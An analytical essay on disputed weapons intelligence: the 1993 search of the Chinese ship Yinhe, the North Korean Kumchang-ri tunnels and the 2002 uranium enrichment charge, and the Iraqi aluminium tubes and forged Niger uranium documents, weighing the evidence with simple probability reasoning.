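The Yinhe, a Chinese container ship with a crew of 28, left China for the Persian Gulf in mid-July 1993. American officials believed it was carrying thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, a precursor of nerve agents. The State Department attributed the information to "a number of credible sources", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalled the affair in a 2001 interview excerpted in van Heijst's *Spy vs Spy* (2018). He said that his colleagues thought they had "solid gold intelligence" and that Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, was determined to stop the cargo.

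Officials first asked China's foreign ministry, without explaining why, whether Chinese law forbade selling such a chemical abroad, and the ministry said it did. The officials did not make their accusation until the ship had left Chinese ports, because the CIA feared that China would get rid of the evidence. According to Tkacik, customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's manifest but could not open it because the crew had packed the containers too tightly. In Jakarta, American military attachés watched the ship throughout its twelve hours in port. Tkacik was speaking eight years later, and some of his dates do not match the press reports.

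China made the dispute public in early August, accusing the United States of "bullying" and saying that the cargo for Iran was paper products, metals and machine parts. American ships and aircraft followed the Yinhe, which spent 24 days waiting in international waters. According to Chinese accounts, Washington cut off the ship's GPS signal and made Gulf states turn it away. The Los Angeles Times reported instead that American diplomats spent days persuading Gulf states to let it dock for an inspection. Both accounts of the diplomacy could be true if Washington wanted the ship to dock only where it would be searched.

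The Independent reported that President Jiang Zemin had told visiting American congressmen the ship carried no banned chemicals, and that China had offered to let inspectors check the cargo in Dubai. The governments eventually settled on the Saudi port of Dammam, where Saudi officials would direct the search. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) called the arrangement novel and complex. It let American experts see inside the containers without China submitting directly to an American inspection.

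Tkacik recalled that about 23 people from the CIA attended. They went straight to the suspect container and found "toys, ballpoint pens, and a lot of anodyne stuff". The inspectors then searched the rest of the ship's 600 containers. On 4 September the State Department admitted that the inspectors had found neither chemical.

The department called the inconvenience to China "unfortunate" but did not apologise. China demanded a formal apology and $13 million in damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. One senior American official said privately that he did not care whether the chemicals had been aboard, because the search had shown that the United States would act against dangerous exports. This is a poor argument, because the threat of a search deters smugglers only if honest shippers can expect not to be searched, and they cannot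 expect that from a government that does not care whether its accusations are true.

### Why an empty ship did not settle the matter

Some officials still believed the original intelligence. They argued that the ship had left China with the chemicals and that the crew had since dumped them or, as a Los Angeles Times editorial (1993) mentioned, moved them to another vessel at night.

The strength of this argument depends on how easily the crew could have removed the chemicals unseen. Suppose an official was initially 95% sure that the chemicals were aboard. If the crew had a one-in-five chance of removing them unseen, the empty search should have lowered the official's confidence only to 79%. If the chance was one in fifty, his or her confidence should have fallen to 28%. "You can't track a ship minute by minute," the senior official said, but a commentator in the South China Morning Post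 pointed out that the US Navy had watched the Yinhe closely all the way. The tight packing that stopped the Singaporean customs officers would have hampered the crew too. The crew therefore probably had little chance of removing the chemicals secretly, though the public does not know how continuous the surveillance was.

Before the search, Tkacik's colleagues had also wondered whether China was deliberately misleading them. He said they never worked out whether it had or whether "a certain container just never made it to the right place". Di Hua, an arms control researcher at Stanford, argued in 1994 that the chemicals had appeared on the ship's first manifest but that Chinese customs had restricted their export. If so, American intelligence had an accurate record of a planned shipment that did not go ahead. The accusation would still be a false positive, because the United States claimed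 the chemicals were on the ship.

According to Tkacik, Chinese officials answered later American accusations by citing the Yinhe and saying they were no longer listening, although China's record on weapons exports at the time was poor. Joseph Fewsmith, a China specialist at Boston University, told a House hearing in 2001 that Chinese people had repeatedly cited the ship as an example of American bullying. The political scientists Joseph Cheng and Ngok King-lun later found that the affair had influenced how China saw the collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan that year. Chinese media have presented the alleged loss of GPS as an "unforgettable humiliation" that led China to build its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou.

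The search did not rupture relations with the United States. Jiang responded with a policy of building confidence and avoiding confrontation, despite criticism from hardliners and some in the military.

### How a North Korean tunnel became a nuclear site

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle its graphite-moderated reactors and related plants, which could supply plutonium for bombs, and to let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, and for 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year in the meantime. It also promised to move gradually towards normal relations.

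With the IAEA watching Yongbyon, the main nuclear site, American intelligence began looking for secret work elsewhere. Torrey Froscher, a retired CIA analyst, warns in *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2019) that analysts who firmly believe hidden activity is under way somewhere are likely to find some even if it does not exist. In 1994 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, told Congress that North Korea would continue its weapons programme whatever it signed. Froscher thinks this conviction probably contributed to the DIA's conclusion in 1998 that North Korea was building copies of its Yongbyon plutonium plants under a mountain at Kumchang-ri.

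Satellites had photographed tunnels and pipelines at Kumchang-ri since 1989. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, analysts grew more suspicious when they learned the military construction unit that had built Yongbyon was working at the site. The excavated soil suggested a space big enough for a reactor or a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and nearby dams could have supplied cooling water. The Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni* also cites South Korean reports of a high-voltage fence, an artificial lake and a large guard force.

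Most of this would be nearly as likely at any other kind of secret military site. Fences and guards are normal there, and an army construction unit may build many things besides reactors. Kenneth Quinones, a former State Department official who had often visited North Korea, argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that the country relied on underground facilities for various purposes. He urged the United States to inspect the site before drawing conclusions.

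The suspicion became public on 17 August 1998, three days before the strike on al-Shifa. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998), the New York Times reported that American agencies had found a huge underground complex and believed it to be the centrepiece of an effort to revive the frozen weapons programme. Other reports, including the Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say*, put completion two to six years away. That article also noted that national security officials had reached no conclusion.

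There were good reasons to hesitate. Workers had not yet begun pouring cement for the foundation, and building a reactor underground would be extremely difficult. According to another FAS page, officials in three key US agencies who tracked secret nuclear programmes had not heard of any such development. Quinones thought that intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence policy on North Korea. By October, a South Korean opposition politician was claiming that the North could soon make enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year, although nobody from outside the country had yet entered the tunnels.

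### The bargain over access

The Clinton administration told North Korea that refusing access to Kumchang-ri would endanger the Agreed Framework. A new graphite-moderated reactor there would already have violated the agreement. But if the site was only an unfinished tunnel with no nuclear purpose, an American withdrawal would have ended a working freeze on plutonium over a mistaken suspicion.

North Korea first said it used the Kumchang-ri site to store food and demanded $300 million to let Americans in. It dropped the cash demand in December 1998, according to the Arms Control Association. In February it asked for a million tons of grain instead, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*. It also began to describe the site as related to national security but not nuclear. The change of story looked suspicious, but a state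 with a conventional military secret might well have lied too.

On 16 March 1999 the United States and North Korea issued a *U.S.-DPRK Joint Press Statement* (1999). North Korea would provide "satisfactory access" in May and allow further visits to remove concerns about the site's future use. The United States would "take a step to improve political and economic relations", which meant a farming project and food aid. With this wording, neither government had to call the arrangement a sale.

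Fourteen Americans travelled to North Korea on 18 May. They spent 20 to 22 May at the site, where they went through the tunnels repeatedly by routes they chose, and measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex. According to the State Department report in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment in them. The team also looked at dams, an electrical substation and other buildings above ground.

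The department concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. Its size and layout made it unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, and it was poorly designed for reprocessing.

These measurements are much stronger evidence than empty rooms alone. North Korea had nine months between the newspaper story and the visit to remove machinery, but it could not easily have reshaped the tunnels to make them unsuitable for a reactor. When asked whether North Korea had fooled the inspectors, State Department spokesman James Rubin said nobody could pull wool over their eyes "when there wasn't any wool", according to the Acronym Institute.

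A second American team visited in May 2000. North Korea again cooperated, and the team found the same unfinished, empty tunnels, according to the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). The return visit mattered because the first team had reported that North Korea could still make the site suitable for a nuclear plant with substantial modifications. A single inspection could not rule out later modifications, but a right to return let the United States check for them.

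The two visits did not establish what the tunnels were for. According to NTI, a defector said they were an exhaust outlet for a uranium mill about 30 kilometres away, but that would be an unusual way to ventilate a mill. *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites* (Albright and Faragasso, 2026) identifies a probable test site for nuclear weapon components about one kilometre from the tunnels. It stresses that the site is separate from the tunnel complex, and the earliest satellite image it cites for the site dates from 2010. Another group had interpreted the same place as a missile launch site. Even if Albright and Faragasso are right, the DIA was wrong in 1998 about a plutonium plant in the tunnels.

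### The uranium charge of 2002

A bomb can use highly enriched uranium instead of plutonium. States usually enrich uranium by passing it as a gas through large numbers of spinning centrifuges, which gradually raise the share of the isotope uranium-235. Analysts can identify a plutonium reactor fairly easily from satellite images, but an enrichment plant has fewer distinctive features and shows fewer signs of activity, as 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) explains. Inspectors at Yongbyon could therefore confirm that the reactor was shut down without learning much about enrichment elsewhere.

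American officials had seen hints of North Korean purchases for enrichment since the 1980s. By the late 1990s they worried about centrifuge technology from Pakistan. Robert Einhorn, a senior non-proliferation official under Clinton, recalled that the early evidence was "very, very spotty" and consisted of attempts to buy dual-use goods. By the end of Clinton's presidency, American officials had apparently judged that the work was still at the research and development stage.

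New information in 2002 persuaded the Bush administration that North Korea had gone further with enrichment. That October, Assistant Secretary of State James Kelly went to Pyongyang and told North Korean officials that they must dismantle the enrichment programme before any further engagement. Early reports, including the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, described him as confronting them with intelligence data, but Kelly later said he had not presented specific evidence.

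The North Koreans denied the charge, but the next day a senior official, Kang Sok Ju, appeared to admit it. Froscher calls the acknowledgement ambiguous. It supported the accusation, but a government that bargains with threats might also hint at a weapons programme it had barely begun.

In November the CIA gave Congress a one-page estimate, which FAS reproduces. The agency assessed that North Korea had started its centrifuge programme about two years earlier and had begun seeking materials in large quantities in 2001. It said it had "recently learned" that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year and could be fully operational "as soon as mid-decade".

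That phrase gave an earliest date, not the date the CIA thought most likely. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Beyond the Agreed Framework* gives a more alarming estimate, reportedly held by some officials, that North Korea might begin producing as much as six bombs' worth a year sometime between January 2004 and January 2006. Such a plant would probably need more than 1,000 centrifuges, and it was unclear whether American intelligence knew where it was, according to Fox News' *U.S. Fears Nuclear Weapons Production Line in North Korea*. So Washington may have had no particular site to ask to see, unlike at Kumchang-ri.

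By 2007 the agencies still claimed that North Korea had sought an enrichment capability, but they were less certain that the work had continued and that it had reached the scale of a production plant. Joseph DeTrani, who coordinated intelligence on North Korea, told a Senate committee that they had "mid-confidence" that the programme still existed. The National Interest's *Exposed* quotes an official assessment that similarly expressed "at least moderate confidence" that North Korea's past effort was continuing, but said the agencies did not know how far it had got. The failure in Iraq may have made them more cautious, but the difficulty of finding the plant was sufficient reason for doubt.

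In November 2010, North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, a new hall at Yongbyon. They said it held 2,000 working centrifuges and that they had started building it in April 2009. Hecker saw the machines but could not independently check what they were producing. North Korea is unlikely to have installed so many in nineteen months without earlier experience elsewhere, so the visit strongly supported the claim that a hidden programme had existed for years.

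The hall was newer than the one the CIA had described in 2002, so it did not show that the agency had been right about a plant in the middle of the decade. An aircraft plant at Kusong may have held up to 300 centrifuges at an early stage, according to a 2016 think-tank report cited in The Korea Times (2026), far fewer than the CIA's estimate would require. Another candidate is Kangson, near Pyongyang, where the main building dates from the early 2000s. The 38 North article argued in 2020 that Kangson was not an enrichment plant, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Facilities* later estimated that it held about 7,500 centrifuges. Even if that estimate is right, the building's age does not show when centrifuges started running there.

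The 2002 accusation was therefore correct that North Korea had an enrichment programme. The public evidence still does not settle whether officials overstated how large the programme was and how soon it would produce weapons material.

### What ended the Agreed Framework

On 14 November 2002, the consortium that supplied North Korea's fuel oil under the Agreed Framework said it would stop deliveries. North Korea announced on 12 December that it was restarting Yongbyon. It cut the IAEA's seals ten days later and expelled the inspectors at the end of the month. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. By the end of June it had extracted enough plutonium from stored fuel for four or five weapons, according to Froscher. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

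One explanation is that North Korea destroyed the agreement by cheating. The text did not mention enrichment, but it required North Korea to keep taking steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. A state that freezes one route to a bomb while secretly developing another defeats the purpose of the agreement, even if it can dispute the wording. North Korea also chose to expel the inspectors and extract the plutonium.

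Critics of the accusation can reply that Washington gave up an actual restraint because of a plant that did not yet work. The inspectors were guarding about 8,000 used fuel rods, which the Carnegie Endowment (2003) estimated contained enough plutonium for five or six weapons. On the CIA's figure of two weapons a year from 2005, the uranium plant would have needed until about 2007 to match what North Korea extracted from the rods by June 2003. By that estimate, ending the freeze gave North Korea material for its first few bombs sooner than the secret plant would have. The argument is weaker if the plant could make enough uranium for six weapons a year from 2004, and it assumes that the freeze would otherwise have lasted.

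That assumption is doubtful. A 1999 article in the Nonproliferation Review had already called the agreement all but "a dead letter". Congress disliked paying for the oil, and 109,000 of the 500,000 tons due in 1998 were still undelivered at year's end. The new reactors were badly behind schedule, and North Korea complained that the promised economic and diplomatic benefits were slow or missing. Its military threats also made it hard for Japan and South Korea to keep paying for the reactors. Froscher treats the uranium dispute as the immediate cause of the agreement's collapse, alongside several older causes.

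North Korea's cheating gave the United States a good reason to confront it, but the United States had a choice about how to respond. The Clinton administration had known about the suspicious purchases and kept the agreement going. Bush's officials had evidence of a larger effort and distrusted the agreement more. They could have kept sending oil while demanding access, as Clinton's officials had done over Kumchang-ri. North Korea might have refused, or accepted and hidden the centrifuges, but the inspectors would have stayed at Yongbyon a little longer. Froscher suggests that North Korea may have hoped to trade the programme for concessions, though American officials told the Los Angeles Times that it had made no such offer in October.

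The date in the estimate probably mattered less than the claim that North Korea was building a plant at all. If the CIA had said it knew about purchases and research but did not know when production might begin, the case for stopping the oil within weeks would have been weaker, though there would still have been a violation to deal with.

### Who paid for the searches

The search of the Yinhe cost the accused party most. Its owner, a Chinese state shipping company, lost weeks of trade, and the United States refused to pay China's $13 million claim. An accuser that does not have to compensate the innocent has less reason to check its evidence. But Robert Gates, a former CIA director, feared that embarrassment would make officials "super-cautious" about acting on good intelligence. Compensation could make officials even more cautious, but it would also give an innocent state a reason to accept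 a search.

The United States, which had made the accusation, paid for the inspection at Kumchang-ri with food aid. *Foreign Assistance* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, traces 100,000 tons of American food to the project that followed the agreement, plus 1,000 tons of seed potatoes from private charities. During the talks, the United States had also pledged 500,000 tons in response to a UN appeal, according to CBS News. The two amounts of food total 600,000 tons, close to the figure that Benjamin Gilman, who chaired the House committee on foreign relations, complained about. Froscher puts the payment at 400,000 tons. Albright, the secretary of state, denied that the United States had paid for access, but American officials told the auditors that North Korea saw the project partly as something it had received for the inspection.

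The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported Gilman's fear that other states would start "charging the United States for ensuring their compliance". A poor state has a reason to look suspicious if doing so can bring it hundreds of thousands of tons of grain. But the charities estimated that the 100,000 tons of food reached nearly 2.7 million people in a country recovering from famine, though the potato crop failed. Losing the plutonium freeze in 1999 would have been much worse than giving this aid.

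There was no search over enrichment in 2002, so nobody had to pay for one. The United States saved the cost of the fuel oil, and North Korea lost the oil and the promised reactors. South Korea and Japan, which had helped to finance those reactors, now faced a neighbour that was openly making plutonium.

The searches changed fewer minds than one might expect. The State Department accepted what its team found at Kumchang-ri, but in November 1999 a group of House Republicans reported "significant evidence that undeclared nuclear weapons development activity continues", according to the National Security Archive. Their view may have been reasonable, since finding empty tunnels at one site is weak evidence about centrifuges at another, and North Korea was seeking enrichment technology at the time.

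## Iraq's nuclear programme: the aluminium tubes and the Niger documents

In 2002 the United States accused Iraq of hiding the kinds of weapons programmes it had once run. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens, filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and other biological agents, and employed several thousand people in a secret nuclear programme. It concealed much of this until UN inspectors seized uranium enrichment equipment in mid-1991 and Hussein Kamil, who had run its weapons industries, defected in 1995.

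In October 2002, the US agencies completed their National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. CIA's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) described chemical and biological weapons, mobile plants for making biological agents, and a drone probably meant to deliver those agents. The claim about the mobile plants came mostly from a source called Curveball. Most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme around December 1998, when UN inspectors left. They thought it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade, though not before 2007 if it had to make the fissile material itself. The agencies admitted that they lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of these programmes.

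Most of what the public knows about these judgements comes from five later inquiries, which had different tasks. The Iraq Survey Group had to find out what Iraq really had. The US defence secretary and the CIA's director commissioned it, and it worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to *Finding the Truth* by Duelfer, who led its final phase. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the American agencies' prewar assessments and reported in July 2004, according to its *Committee Activities* (2006). In the same month Lord Butler, a former head of Britain's civil service, reported on British intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. President Bush asked the WMD Commission to explain why the American agencies had been so wrong, but it did not examine how policymakers had used the intelligence, according to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*. Sir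 John Chilcot's inquiry reported in 2016 on Britain's whole involvement in Iraq from 2001 to 2009, including the decision to go to war.

### An order for 60,000 tubes

At the end of 2000, American intelligence agencies still did not think Iraq had taken major steps towards a new nuclear programme. The WMD Commission called March 2001 the critical moment, because the agencies learned then that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy. David Albright, a physicist who had taken part in nuclear inspections in Iraq, later interviewed the middlemen and reconstructed the deal in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003).

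In 2000 Iraq's Military Industrialization Commission, which ran weapons production, secretly asked a Baghdad trader for 60,000 tubes at about $15 each. The trader went to a Jordanian company, which made a deal with an Australian company, and the Australian company gave the work to a Chinese factory near Hong Kong. The Australian company's director said his staff had found the request on a public website for the aluminium trade. The factory did not make tubes 81 mm wide and sent 70 mm samples, but the Jordanian company insisted on 81 mm, as one would expect if the tubes had to fit an existing design.

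An Australian official warned the director that the tubes might be going to Iraq and obtained a sample from him. The first 2,000 or so tubes left Hong Kong in late May 2001. Under American pressure, the Chinese government asked the factory to stop production, and Jordanian officials seized the shipment when it arrived. Managers at the factory told the Australian director that the United States had been ready to use military force to stop the shipment.

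The buyers lied about what the tubes were for. The owner of the Jordanian company said that a Canadian firm would turn them into flanges and pulleys for cars, and a letter from the firm said the same. Albright telephoned the man who had signed the letter and found that he was the owner of the Jordanian company. The lie was suspicious, but UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes, even for rockets, unless the UN handled the purchase and inspectors monitored their use. A buyer of rocket parts therefore had almost as much reason to lie as a buyer of centrifuge parts.

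### A rocket casing or a centrifuge rotor

The rotor of a centrifuge is the tube that spins the uranium gas, and its wall has to move at hundreds of metres per second. A thicker wall is not much less likely to break, because the spin pulls outwards on the extra metal too, and the added weight strains the bearings and motor. Designers therefore want a thin wall, and enough width inside the tube for the gas to flow.

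The casing of a small artillery rocket has to contain the pressure of burning propellant. Iraq had copied its 81 mm rocket, the Nasser 81, from an Italian air-to-ground rocket called the Medusa. The table compares the tubes with both uses, using figures mainly from Albright and the WMD Commission.

| | Tubes Iraq ordered | Iraq's 81 mm rocket | Centrifuge rotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | Strong aluminium possible; carbon fibre in Iraq's best machines before 1991 |
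| Outer diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | Wider preferred |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1.0 to 2.8 mm in one old design, as the CIA read it; over 3 mm in another |
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | Shorter, so Iraq would have had to cut the tubes |
| Tolerances | Tight | Looser in earlier production | Tighter than Iraq asked for |
| Coating | Anodised | Useful against corrosion | Lost when the walls are machined thinner |

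The tubes matched the rocket casing exactly in material and dimensions. Iraq had declared to the IAEA in 1996 that it used this alloy in the rocket, years before it ordered the tubes, so it could not have invented the rocket to explain the seizure. To make good rotors from the tubes, Iraq would have had to shorten them and machine metal off the inside and outside, which would have wasted the tight tolerances it was paying for.

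A match this close should have changed the minds even of analysts who strongly suspected a nuclear programme. Suppose an analyst hears that Iraq wants strong aluminium tubes and is 80% sure they are for centrifuges. A buyer of rocket casings would almost certainly order tubes with the rocket's exact dimensions, while perhaps one centrifuge buyer in twenty would do so as a disguise. Learning that the dimensions match should then lower the analyst's confidence to about 17%.

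### Why the CIA saw a centrifuge

The CIA's analysts reasoned that Iraq would build whatever centrifuges it could, and they did not claim that the tubes were ideal for the purpose. The only centrifuges Iraq had built without extensive foreign help were old designs with aluminium rotors. The tubes resembled two such designs, named after the physicist Jesse Beams and the engineer Gernot Zippe. Iraq's own version of the Beams machine had rotor walls more than 3 mm thick.

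The Energy Department, which had the American government's main centrifuge specialists, disagreed. It pointed out that Beams had never got his machine beyond a pilot plant, and it expected Iraq to return to the European design it had been copying with the help of German engineers before the 1991 war. Iraq's prototype of that design, with its carbon-fibre rotor, could separate four to five times as much as a machine built from the 81 mm tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to enrich enough uranium for one weapon a year.

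Iraq's orders eventually exceeded 100,000 tubes. CIA analysts took this as a sign that Iraq was planning an enormous enrichment plant. The Energy Department replied that no country developing nuclear weapons in secret had ever operated so many centrifuges, and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) thought the quantity pointed to rockets. INR had the better argument, because an army uses up rockets and may well want tens of thousands of casings. INR also noted that the buyers had been unusually careless about secrecy, and that the Iraqis had not tested the tubes as they would have tested centrifuge rotors. They had reportedly checked whether the tubes could withstand pressure, which matters for a rocket.

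The CIA's confidence also depended on a mistaken assessment by the army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which the other agencies treated as their authority on conventional weapons. The centre said the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings because it thought the walls were too thick and the material was wrong. CIA analysts took this as expert confirmation of their own view. But Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries had used the same alloy in rockets, and the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81. The Energy Department had circulated those dimensions in August 2001, but the two analysts said they had never received them.

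According to an account that National Review quoted in the CIA's defence, the agency gathered a "red team" of experienced people from Oak Ridge, an Energy Department laboratory, to test its theory that the tubes were for centrifuges. But in early September 2002 the agency rejected a CIA officer's suggestion to get the specifications of the Medusa, because it had already decided that the theory was right. The specifications would have been easy to get and could have shown that it was wrong.

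Analysts also treated ambiguous facts as support. The NIE cited the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that Iraq badly wanted them, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for similar tubes without the tight tolerances. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA and the army centre called this a cover story. Iraq would have said the same either way, so its statement wasn't evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges. Ja'far Diya Ja'far, who had led Iraq's enrichment work before 1991, later told the ISG that rockets would have made a poor cover story because Iraq had trouble importing goods of any kind.

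### The spin tests

All the agencies agreed that Iraq could adapt the tubes for centrifuges, but they disagreed about how well the tubes would work. Before the NIE came out, a CIA contractor reportedly spun a tube successfully at 60,000 revolutions per minute. The NIE called this only a rough indication and said that tests at higher speeds would follow.

The outer wall of an 81 mm tube moves at about 254 metres per second at 60,000 revolutions per minute, and at about 382 metres per second at 90,000. In the standard theory, the most that a rotor of a given length can separate rises with the fourth power of its wall speed, so the higher speed could allow about five times the output. A tube that survived only the lower speed would have made a very poor centrifuge.

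The contractors ran the faster tests in January 2003, and their first results suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that they had not distinguished failures of the tubes from failures of the test equipment. The contractors then sent a "correction" with new data. The CIA took this as evidence that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions per minute, but the Energy Department's specialists disagreed.

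The CIA's objection may have been sound, since a faulty bearing can wreck a good tube. But the agency raised it after an unwelcome result. The outcome would have been more credible if the CIA and the Energy Department had agreed in advance on what would count as a failure. The Senate committee also criticised the CIA's initial reporting of the tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

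Passing the spin test at 90,000 revolutions per minute would have shown little about Iraq's plans. The tubes would have been just as strong if Iraq had bought them for rockets rather than centrifuges, so a pass was about equally likely either way (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Only a clear failure could have done much to settle the dispute.

### What the estimate and the speeches conveyed

About ten agencies each had one vote on the NIE, and the CIA's view of the tubes won. Outside experts complained, Albright reports, that most of the voters knew nothing about centrifuges. A standing committee of nuclear intelligence specialists could have examined the question but, according to one official, never did. British analysts were more cautious than the NIE. They thought Iraq could adapt the tubes but said they had no definitive intelligence that it intended to.

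The NIE called Iraq's attempts to get the tubes and other equipment "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its enrichment programme. It recorded the Energy Department's disagreement about the tubes in a parenthesis and gave INR's fuller dissent at the end of the key judgements. INR thought that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons, but that the evidence did not show that Iraq had renewed its programme.

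The Energy Department thought the tubes were for rockets but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It based this on other evidence, which the WMD Commission later found very thin. Iraq had been trying to buy magnets and balancing machines, but these had other uses. The NIE stated that many workers at a planned magnet factory came from Iraq's old centrifuge programme, but they had worked on a different enrichment method. A claim that Saddam was personally interested in the tubes came from a single report by a foreign intelligence service, and two CIA officers who had been at the relevant meeting remembered it differently. The department's representative later admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding. There is a separate dispute about whether political pressure shaped the estimate more widely.

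The department's position meant that INR was the only agency to reject the conclusion about the nuclear programme. A count of the agencies' positions would have shown near-unanimity, even though the government's best-qualified specialists had rejected the main evidence for that conclusion.

At first, the public heard even less about the disagreement. On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told CNN that the tubes "really are only suited for nuclear weapons programs". By then the Energy Department had been arguing the opposite inside the government for more than a year. According to Albright, officials acknowledged the opposition only after his institute revealed it.

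The public version of the estimate, CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), was also worded more confidently than the secret one. The secret version began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public version omitted "We judge that", presenting a judgement as a fact. The public version mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these specialists included the government's own centrifuge experts.

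In a speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003, Colin Powell, the secretary of state, acknowledged the dispute but sided with the CIA. According to remarks published by the White House (2003), he argued that successive batches of tubes showed "a progression to higher and higher levels of specification", including an anodised coating on the latest batch. He found it odd that Iraq would take such trouble over a rocket that was going to explode.

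The coating and the tight specifications had ordinary explanations. The tubes from the 2001 order already had a coating. The alloy corrodes in damp conditions, and the ISG later learned that corrosion from poor storage had sometimes made the rockets misfire. The ISG also heard that the rockets had varied in range and accuracy, and that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications to try to fix this. Their demanding superior wanted quick results, so they did not analyse the cause, and some of them wanted to look effective.

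The ISG found the rocket explanation imperfect. Just before the war, Iraq was accepting lower-quality tubes from its own factories for the same rockets while still trying to import better ones, so the rockets may not have needed such high specifications. The ISG attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear of senior officials. The centrifuge theory had a worse problem, because Iraq already owned 500 tons of aluminium shafts 120 mm in diameter, a better width for rotors, and was using them up in its rocket work.

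### The Niger documents

The second famous nuclear claim was that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, in West Africa. A foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about this in late 2001 and early 2002. One included a purported "verbatim text" of an agreement, supposedly signed in July 2000, for 500 tons of yellowcake, or concentrated uranium ore.

Vice President Cheney asked for more information, and in February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract. He also said an Iraqi delegation had met him in June 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations". He took this to mean they wanted to talk about uranium, but he let the subject drop because of the UN sanctions. His account was weak evidence that Iraq was interested in buying uranium and fairly good evidence that there was no deal,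 although the CIA warned that Wilson's contacts knew their remarks might reach Washington.

The NIE mentioned the supposed deal but left it out of the key judgements, and only the Energy Department gave it much weight. INR called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious". A sale would have given Iraq uranium that inspectors did not know about. But Iraq already had about 500 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium in storage, and it had no working enrichment plant.

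On 9 October 2002, days after the NIE, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the sale. That month INR told the other agencies that it seriously doubted the documents were genuine. The CIA's analysts did not obtain copies until several months later, and they kept answering policymakers' questions without mentioning INR's doubts. On 28 January 2003 President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Iraq had recently sought "significant quantities of uranium from Africa".

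The IAEA soon established that the documents were forgeries. Its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, explained in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that its staff had compared their format, contents and signatures with those of genuine correspondence obtained from Niger's government. The documents had flawed letterheads, wrong titles for officials and forged signatures. One cited an outdated law to authorise the sale. Another mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

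When the CIA finally examined the documents, it agreed that they were forged. It also concluded that the three original reports had relied on them, so the reports and the documents had never been separate pieces of evidence. The CIA withdrew the reports in April 2003. The agencies could have found the mistaken date by checking a calendar at any point in the nearly six months from October 2002.

### The British claim

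In September 2002, before the documents reached the embassy in Rome, the British government published its own claim that Iraq had "sought" significant quantities of uranium from Africa. In 2004 the Butler review judged this claim well founded. It found that Britain had intelligence from several sources that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999 to acquire uranium, and that the government did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment. The review also considered the intelligence credible because uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. It accepted that the evidence did not show Iraq had bought any uranium.

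The forgery alone does not refute the British claim. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) likewise cautioned that forged documents about one sale could not show that Iraq had never sought uranium. But a finding that officials had reasonable grounds for a claim in 2002 does not establish that the claim was true.

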